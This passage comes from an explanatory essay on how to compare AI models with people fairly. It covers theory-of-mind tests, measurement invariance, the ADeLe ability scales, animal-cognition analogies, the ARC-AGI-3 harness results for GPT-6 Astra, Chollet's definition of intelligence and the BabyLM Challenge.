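| A friend Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
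| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Some of the new stories are a little odd. The one with the phone call still includes the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. But the answer about Mark is hard to excuse, because Mark put the cat there himself and knows where it is. The wording of the question also mattered. In the story with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed the prompt about Sam's belief with "chocolate", but "popcorn" was more likely when the prompt was about Sam being delighted with the bag because she loved eating what was in it. Ullman at first reported an error on that second prompt too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt.

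Ullman uses an example to explain why eight failures can matter despite dozens of successes. A machine correctly answers 100 problems such as 3 × 7 but fails completely at 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but the failure suggests that it has memorised a table and never learned to multiply. This is a good argument when the failures are systematic and the new items require only the ability being tested.

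Ullman's stories require more than reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story of the transparent bag a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model that lacks this common sense about seeing could fail the test even if it reasoned well about beliefs, so a failure needs as much interpretation as a pass.

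Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found both kinds of misleading result. They compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but did badly on stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a guest might call the curtains hideous, unaware that the host has just chosen them. LLaMA2 did better than people on these stories, but its advantage proved illusory when the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. They suspect that LLaMA2 just tended to answer that people didn't know. GPT-4 had apparently made the right inference but answered too cautiously to commit to it.

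Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. A jay that hides its food again after another jay has watched might be reasoning about what the other bird knows, or it might have learned that food disappears when others are around. Researchers design experiments in which these explanations predict different behaviour, and they rely on many such experiments instead of a single decisive one. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends the same approach for language models, with more effort to rule out learned associations.

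We can't assume that current models make GPT-3.5's errors. Ullman expected later models to pass his variations. He argued that even then people could reasonably doubt that the models had a theory of mind, because children learn from far less input and we have reason to think that they work differently. He also worried that developers can train on variations once researchers publish them. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, raises the same concern about the older tests, since the standard stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. It reports that large models such as GPT-4 pass the original form of a harder Sally-Anne test, about what one character thinks another believes, but don't always pass reworded forms.

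*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) attributes much of the dispute to confusion over whether a model has to match people's answers or the mental processes behind them. Someone who wants a chatbot to predict how customers will react to a letter needs only the answers, provided they are also accurate for unfamiliar letters. Ullman's experiment matters for this purpose too, because it shows that a model can do well on the usual stories and fail on slightly different ones.

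### Whether to stop using human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests instead. They compare giving a language model a human test to attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate test items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the meaning of a score depends on that work. Nobody has done this work for language models, and Sühr and colleagues doubt it would yield the same traits. Anxiety, for instance, may be meaningless for a model.

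They do not claim to prove that models lack personality or intelligence. They propose a test of whether the same measuring model fits both groups. In the simplest case, the answer to item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ is a fixed starting point and εᵢ is noise. Researchers can estimate these quantities separately from people's answers and from models' answers. If λ for "I am talkative" is high among people and near zero among models, the statement measures sociability in people but not in models. Sühr and colleagues report that a personality test fails this check.

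Such a check requires a population of models, so Kearns's doubt that language models form one applies here too. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether a model that can play many characters counts as one test-taker or many. Sühr and colleagues present these as open problems, and their proposal for new tests depends on solving or working around them.

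Sühr and colleagues' advice seems right for claims about traits but too strong for claims about task performance. A typing test, for example, shows how fast a program types, whatever produces the keystrokes. They accept that comparisons with people can be informative and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they object to treating the results as measurements of intelligence.

Romero and colleagues defend using the same scales for people and machines by arguing that both tend to fail on the same items, if difficulty is measured well. They cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a study of 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. It rated the difficulty of each item, such as an addition, an anagram or a science question, by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" into "fee" has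 a difficulty of 18, and unscrambling an anagram of "acknowledgements" has a difficulty of 97. The models' success rates fell as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high in nearly every case.

But the models did not become reliable on easy items. No LLaMA model got 60 per cent right at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. A person who can unscramble "acknowledgements" will hardly ever miss "fee", but a model's success on a hard item was much weaker evidence that it would succeed on an easy one.

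The correlation is also weaker on some tests. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared the difficulty of more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams for students and for models. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.33, so a question's difficulty for students explained only about a tenth of the variation in its difficulty for models. Licensing questions probably differ less in difficulty than "fee" and "acknowledgements" do, and models that make few mistakes leave little variation to explain, both of which would lower the correlation. Still, anyone who used the students' results to predict which questions the models would miss would often be wrong.

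Even a perfect correlation would not establish measurement invariance. In the example where training makes every item three units easier, the items keep the same order of difficulty for people and for the model, but the model gets credit for three units of ability it lacks. The correlation is evidence that a scale of difficulty can be informative about machines, but it does not justify using human norms to infer a machine's ability.

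### Rating what an item demands

ADeLe, the set of rubrics that Romero and colleagues calibrated, does not use human norms. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) explains that each rubric illustrates its levels with example items. The Sally-Anne task might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings that five people had agreed on.

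A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that demand no higher level of any other ability. For example, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62 per cent of the relevant items correctly and has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. If the testers repeated the hardest items 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the model's success rate at each level would not change. Adding other models or people to the study would not change the ability either.

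Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands can predict whether the model will succeed. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that a predictor based on these ratings was right about 88 per cent of the time on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model succeeds on 80 per cent of items, always predicting success would be right 80 per cent of the time. But the method also did better than the alternatives the researchers tried, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

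Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also rate features that make an item easier or harder without changing the ability it calls for. A question with ten simple additions gives more chances for error than a question with one, and a question with four options allows a lucky guess. To deal with contamination, they rate how unlikely it is that an item has appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. GPT-4o estimates this without searching the training data, so the rating could miss an obscure item that a model has memorised.

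ADeLe meets some of the objections to human tests. It leaves out human abilities that its designers consider uninformative about AI, such as processing speed, and it doesn't assume that a model good at one thing is good at another. However, its designers chose the scales in advance, and the *ADELE technical blog* says they rest on the assumption that people, animals and machines may share a moderate number of basic capabilities. Good predictions support this assumption but don't establish it by the standard of Borsboom and colleagues. For example, a model might succeed on items rated low for modelling minds and fail on items rated high only because the harder stories are longer and less familiar.

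Experiments could separate these explanations, and Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can run some on models that they can't run on people. Developers can train two copies of a small model on the same text but leave the test questions out for one of them, whereas psychologists can't raise the same child twice. If the copy trained without the test does just as well, contamination isn't the explanation. For the largest models, a second training run would be extremely expensive, and outside researchers usually don't know what data was used in the first.

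## Fair test conditions for people and machines

A bad score needs as much checking as a good one. If a small language model is asked which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told to reply with 1 or 2, it may well choose the wrong one. But the same model often gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods in 2024 and concluded that answering the question also takes an ability to judge sentences on request, which is separate from knowing that "child" goes with "has".

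A model's competence can be better than its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers tend to overlook this possibility. They know that a machine can do well for the wrong reasons, but when it makes a bizarre mistake, they often conclude that it works quite differently from a person. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, a phrase from animal research, in which neither side fails because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

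### Removing the obstacles

Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. To find out whether they know, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated. The babies stared longer at the floating object, apparently because it surprised them. This suggests that they already knew something about gravity but were too clumsy to show it when they handled toys.

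Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees that live among English speakers don't learn to talk, but the reason might be the shape of their vocal tracts. In the 1970s researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract.

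Firestone describes similar experiments with image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier call a cat a dog. One study gave classifiers a human limitation by first passing the pictures through a model of the retina. The changes that still fooled the classifiers gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Another study gave people a limitation that classifiers have, which is having to choose from a fixed list of labels. Classifiers label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", and people who had to choose from such a list picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

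Sometimes a fair comparison needs different materials for each group. Psychologists who study rewards give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because money doesn't motivate a rat. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret results.

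Unfair test conditions do not explain every difference between people and machines. In 2018, researchers reported that networks of a common type could not learn to tell whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, the best network performed at about chance after a million examples, while people needed six examples. Firestone accepted this as a real difference between people and those networks because poor eyesight, a restricted list of answers or unsuitable pictures could not explain it.

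### Apes and children

Psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about how to compare them fairly with humans. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner gave the name **anthropofabulation** to the mistake of defining an ability by the level humans reach while also exaggerating that level. For example, some researchers deny that animals can remember past events because they think such memory requires consciously replaying the experience. But people reconstruct much of what they remember and often sincerely report details that never happened, so many human memories would fail a standard of accurate replay.

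Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote that an explanation of something people and animals both do must apply to both. In practice, this means being equally sceptical about each. The primatologist Christophe Boesch found that the conditions in nearly every experiment comparing apes' and humans' understanding of other minds favoured the humans. Children worked with other humans, often with a parent nearby and familiar objects to handle, while the apes were captives who also had to work with humans.

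*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) describes an experiment by van der Goot and colleagues on how apes and one-year-old children ask for things they can't reach. About half the children pointed at a toy from where they were. None of the apes gestured towards the food until they had gone as close to it as they could. Van der Goot and colleagues concluded that only humans have the shared understanding that makes pointing from a distance worthwhile. But the toys were less than 2 metres from the children, and the food was 6 metres from the apes.

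Leavens and others had observed 166 chimpanzees with food at about the distances used for the children. Roughly half signalled from a distance, and half moved closer first, much like the children. This result removes the main reason for thinking that van der Goot and colleagues had found a difference between the species. It doesn't prove that apes and children understand pointing in the same way. The study matched only the distance, and the chimpanzees were still in cages.

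Experience before the test matters as well. In another study, children aged two and a half to three were better than a group of apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Most of the apes had lived in institutions from birth, but the two that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Two apes are too few for a firm conclusion, but a researcher who looked only at the group average would have missed their scores.

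### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, find similar mistakes in research on language models. One is **auxiliary oversight**, the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. The form of a test can hide an ability, as Hu and Frank's question about grammar shows, and so can a limit on computation. In one experiment, a model had to work out why somebody needed larger jars to make lamps from glow sticks. After a few rounds of internal computation, it favoured the answer that the jars were too big, but after more rounds it correctly chose the answer that the glow sticks were too big.

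Other processes in a network can also interfere with a method it has learned. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Partway through training, a network could contain a general method for finding the answer and still fail on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its test scores improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

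A model's defenders could blame any failure on some extra demand of the test. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of the grammar question suggests two safeguards. The extra demand must actually lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability the researchers want to measure.

It isn't always clear whether a demand of a test is separate from the ability being tested. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when she and Martha Lewis changed the order of the alphabet, people solved the new puzzles about as well as the old ones, but GPT models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting letters' positions,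 which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet in front of them. If a model solves the puzzles once it can run code, its earlier failures are poor evidence that it can't reason by analogy. But ordinary people solved the puzzles without code, so on the task reading the models were still worse at them, whatever the reason.

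Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake **mechanistic chauvinism**, which is refusing to credit a machine with an ability because its method differs from the one people use. A network might add numbers by an algorithm that no school teaches. If the algorithm works for sums the network has never seen, they argue, the network can add. A table of memorised sums would not count, because it is useless for any sum it doesn't contain.

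Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a list of requirements. Someone might object that it has to be the standard because it is the only undisputed example we have. But if reasoning is defined as something done by nerve cells, no experiment on a computer could find any.

### Crediting a machine with too much

The opposite error is **anthropomorphism**, or attributing human qualities to something without enough evidence. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* quotes Mitchell warning against a common form of it, which is assuming that a machine has surpassed people at a general ability because it beat them on a test named after that ability.

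A horse called Clever Hans is the classic example of a test subject using unintended cues from the questioner. In Germany in the early 1900s, he answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards by tapping a hoof, even without his trainer, and an official investigation in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression, which Pfungst couldn't suppress in himself even when he tried.

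Mitchell recommends that AI researchers adopt six principles from the study of babies and animals:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are studying.
2. Doubt your own hypotheses as well as other people's, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether success carries over to new ones.
4. Investigate how the test-taker reaches its answers.
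5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Study the errors, and publish results that go against the hypothesis.

Following the second principle can take years. A 2007 experiment seemed to show that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed it. The original researchers disputed this, but in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

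Mitchell's own group applied several of the principles to ConceptARC, a set of simple visual puzzles. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked people and three AI models from 2025 to state the rule as well as produce the resulting grid. When people got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. In the remaining cases, the model's rule was wrong, or it fitted the examples but missed the idea behind the puzzle.

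Many of the unintended rules relied on details that would not carry over to other puzzles, so counting them as failures need not be mechanistic chauvinism. The researchers gave the models the grids as numbers, with 2 for red and 8 for light blue, because the models did badly with pictures. This format also gave them a shortcut, and one model based its rule on properties of the numbers, which people never saw.

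When given pictures, the models sometimes stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, for example because they misjudged its size. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning when they received numbers and sometimes understated it when they received pictures. A stated rule doesn't always show how a model got its answer, but here the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones.

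### Nested sentences

A reader of "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old" has to connect "are" with "keys" across two other nouns. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were better than language models at difficult sentences like this, with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback on their answers, while the models had received only the test sentences.

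In 2023 Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison with a few worked examples in the models' prompts. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The earlier gap came at least partly from unequal preparation.

The examples more likely showed the models what the task was than taught them grammar they lacked, because a handful of sentences is unlikely to teach anyone how English verbs agree with their subjects. Any objection that the examples taught the models grammar would apply equally to the people, who also had training.

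Scoring can also be unequal. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, in discussing anthropofabulation, that testers may demand near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips. If people and models are tested under the same conditions, their errors should count in the same way.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem with a current model. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it carry forward any notes it writes, but the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

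The scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the results for every setting, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
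| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

Switching the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 45 at high effort. The amount of reasoning matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model that reasons a little loses conclusions it hasn't written down.

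Astra also ran more efficiently with the Provider Adapter, the harness that gave it higher scores. Across the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter and was more than three times as fast. Presumably Astra spent much of its time with the Standard harness working out things it had already worked out.

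A person playing one of these games remembers from one move to the next what she is trying to do and why. With the Standard harness, Astra lost its reasoning between moves and had to rely on its notes. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, so it is closer to how a person plays, but only roughly. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, whereas the Provider Adapter can preserve long stretches of reasoning. The Standard harness also let Astra take notes, while the people in ARC Prize's study had no scratch pad.

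ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is the better basis for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

That last expectation is stricter than a comparison with the average human, though it is a reasonable goal for engineers, since deciding what to write down takes some intelligence. ARC Prize says the games test exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals and planning, but does not list memory. The human baseline also comes from people who could remember the whole game. To get a baseline for the Standard harness, researchers could follow Firestone's suggestion of limiting people as machines are limited.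 For example, they might have a different person make each move, with only the previous players' notes to go on. People would almost certainly do worse than in the original study, though it's hard to guess by how much.

The scores of 97 to 100 per cent are therefore more relevant for comparing Astra with people on these games. They show that Astra could solve the games when it kept its reasoning, and that its lower scores came largely from losing that reasoning. They don't show that Astra would remember last week's instructions, because the reasoning has to last only until the end of a game.

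ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no way to run code.

### What to match and what to report

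A headline can report both scores, as Buntz (2026) did in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. A fair comparison also needs equivalent instructions and a similar amount of practice for people and machines, which Lakretz and colleagues' test did not provide. If one side has a calculator, notes or a way to run code, the other should have it too, or the researchers should report the difference.

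The number of attempts can greatly change a result. A system that solves a puzzle 30 per cent of the time will succeed about 97 per cent of the time if it makes ten independent attempts and the testers count only the best one. The people in ARC Prize's study had one attempt at each game, so a machine's best result out of ten would not be comparable with theirs.

Time and cost are harder to match because they mean different things for people and machines. In ten minutes, a person can think through a few dozen moves, while a computer might do far more or far less, depending on the hardware. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Most of that was for their time and willingness to take part. The electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Neither figure includes the cost of raising the person, and the price of a run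 doesn't include the cost of training Astra. Researchers can at least report the time, the tokens and the price, and say what the price covers.

Some test conditions can't be made the same for people and machines. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, and that a driver looking out for pedestrians can't set aside everything else she knows about them. Testers can also restart a model from the same state for every attempt at a game, but they can't erase a person's memory of earlier attempts.

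Past experience is the hardest condition to match. Leavens and colleagues could look for apes that had grown up among people, but no tester can find a person who has read the text Astra was trained on, or a copy of Astra that spent its first twenty years growing up as a human. Researchers can only describe, as far as they know, what each side could have learned before the test.

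## Ability already acquired and ability to learn

A woman who plays chess well had to learn the game, so her skill is evidence that she could learn many other things. A chess program may have the same skill because programmers wrote rules for it or because it trained on millions of practice games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill through built-in knowledge or training data. Researchers can't give a person and a machine the same prior knowledge and experience, so he proposed a definition of intelligence that takes both into account.

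### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given what it starts with and what it experiences. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- **Value** is how much we care about the task.
- **Skill** is the level the system reaches after learning.
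- **Generalisation difficulty** runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system can't get from the simplest program that would have handled its practice perfectly.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts learning the task.
- **Experience** is the relevant and new information that the system receives while learning. A repeated lesson counts only if the learner still had something to gain from it.

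Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these terms. Suppose a program is learning to label points on a line as true or false. Its practice examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true, and they fit the simple rule that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 then turns out to be true, the rule fails, but a program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. A task where the simple rule never fails has a generalisation difficulty of zero, and success at it adds nothing to the score.

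Suppose two people learn a card game equally well. Value and skill are both 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each player already knows a tenth of the solution from playing similar games. One needs experience worth 0.3 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.25. The other needs 0.9 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5.

The formula seems to remove the advantage of a long training history because training increases the denominator. Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score in two ways, since it raises the priors and, in Chollet's full version, also lowers the generalisation difficulty.

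Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the score depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet therefore recommends a simpler comparison, in which researchers choose tasks that both systems can learn, set a skill level that both can reach, make sure both systems start with similar priors, and see which needs less experience. He presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

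### A child's words and a model's tokens

Estimates from day-long recordings suggest that a child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million by the age of ten. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025 that anyone can download, on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 27 trillion words. By these estimates, Qwen3's training set contains between 390,000 and 1.35 million times as many words as a child hears by the age of ten.

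But words are only part of a child's experience. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. Chollet's formula counts only relevant and new information, though, and an hour of looking at the same kitchen provides little of that for its size in bytes. Children born blind receive none of this data and still learn to talk and reason, so visual data can't explain most of the gap in words between children and language models.

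The ratio doesn't show that a model needs that much text to learn what a ten-year-old knows about language, because developers also want the model to learn tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages from the same text. Researchers have to train models on less text to find out how much the language itself requires.

### Training on a child's share

In the two standard tracks of the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, competitors train a language model on at most 100 million or 10 million words. The official collection for the 100-million-word track includes 29 million words of conversations with children, along with children's books, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

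*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models did about as well as a much larger Llama model at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Llama was trained on trillions of tokens, so most of that text was evidently unnecessary for this test. The small models still did worse than people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

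Recent progress has been uneven. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baseline, which was the previous year's winning design. In 2026, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best score of 80.75 per cent on the English grammar test as of early May, by a model in the 100-million-word track. When researchers introduced that test in 2020, individual people chose the intended sentence about 89 per cent of the time.

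*Qwenfant* (2026) describes a model that led the multilingual track when its developers submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. They achieved this partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. This kept the word count low, but the large model had learned to summarise from far more text. If a company trained a small model entirely on lessons written by a large one, the small model's word count would leave out most of the experience behind its skill. A child's word count leaves out something similar, because parents also choose and simplify what they say.

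Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) find in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that models trained on realistic amounts of text generally score below people on syntax tests. Making the text more like what children hear has mixed effects, and one winning model used no child-directed speech at all. They also point out that many models go through their text ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Ten passes over 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, and Chollet's formula would count the later passes as experience for as long as the model kept learning from them.

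Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first challenge that models can learn robust facts about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way a child does. This seems right for grammar, and it weakens the claim that these networks need a hundred thousand times more text than a child. But the results on conversation and GLUE show that much of the gap remains.

Learning from examples in a prompt clearly takes more text. The BabyLM organisers had hoped to test models this way, but 100 million words were too few for the ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, equivalent to at least 19 times BabyLM's limit. Current models therefore get their ability to learn a new task quickly at least partly from training on far more language than a child encounters.

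### When the clock starts

Whether pretraining counts as priors or as experience depends on when we say the system's learning began. If it began when the network's weights were still random, pretraining is experience, like schooling. If it began with the finished model that a customer uses, the results of pretraining are priors.

The best-known argument for comparing training with evolution comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A colt can walk within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned it by trial and error. Zador argued that animals owe much of their behaviour to brain wiring shaped by evolution, and that this wiring also lets them learn quickly. An artificial network starts with hardly any such structure, so its training has to supply what an animal gets from evolution as well as what it learns. If so, comparing a model's trillions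 of tokens with a child's millions of words would be unfair, because the child's count leaves out hundreds of millions of years of selection.

However, evolution could pass on only a small part of what happened to our ancestors. Zador estimates that the human genome can hold at most about a gigabyte of information, while a full list of the brain's connections would take several hundred thousand times as much. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 470 times Zador's limit for the genome.

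Evolution and pretraining also differ in what they supply. Chollet points out that evolution can encode only knowledge of things that stay the same for a very long time and affect survival. He uses **Core Knowledge**, a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with some grasp of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. Other primates share much of this. Pretraining also supplies knowledge that no genome contains, such as the rules of chess and the plot of *Hamlet*, so it isn't equivalent to evolution alone.

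Chollet's treatment of priors makes the comparison even harder. He wants tests to control for knowledge about the world, but not for built-in learning strategies, because he regards those strategies as intelligence itself. Pretraining seems to supply both. A model that has read thousands of puzzle books has learned particular puzzles and perhaps also a general habit of testing one idea at a time. On his view, it should get credit only for the habit. Chollet admits that the boundary between the two is partly subjective, since knowledge also helps a learner acquire skills.

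So neither comparison fits all of pretraining. If we count pretraining as part of the model's learning, we should count everything the person has learned since birth, including her upbringing. If we measure learning only from the start of a test, her upbringing and the model's pretraining are both priors, and we have to ask how much of the solution each contained.

### Half as many actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its test of unfamiliar games, uses the second starting point. It counts the turns a player takes from first seeing a game, including those spent finding out how it works. It doesn't count reasoning or attempts the model makes internally before submitting a move. A machine that tries everything in the game itself therefore does badly, however fast it is. The designers chose this single number to stand for the resources a player uses, including time and computing,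 and the risks it takes.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and fewer on 96 per cent of levels. The model ran at maximum reasoning effort with the harness that preserved its reasoning. If the median person who completed a level needed 40 actions, a model with that average reduction would need about 19. Before the test's release, ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

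*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report from the foundation, equated action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are closely related, but planning also saves actions. Someone who already knows the rules of a maze can find the shortest route without learning anything, and a computer can compare thousands of routes before taking a step. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from planning better once it knew the rules.

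More importantly, the count includes only experience inside the game. The invented figures below use Chollet's formula to show why this matters, with skill and value set to 1 and generalisation difficulty set to 0.5 in every case.

| Learner | Priors | Experience in the game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Astra, if it starts with as much of the solution as the person | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
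| Astra, if it starts with much more of the solution | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Astra plays identically in both cases, but its ranking depends on what it knew beforehand. With these figures, it ranks above the person until its priors exceed theirs by 0.2, which is how much less experience it needed in the game.

Only training data relevant to a game adds to Astra's priors for it, so the size of the training set doesn't show how strong those priors are. A trillion tokens about cooking would add almost nothing to its priors for a puzzle with coloured blocks, while a few thousand similar games might add a great deal. ARC Prize tried to limit such priors by leaving out language and familiar symbols, designing each game to be different from earlier ones, and making the private games unlike the public ones.

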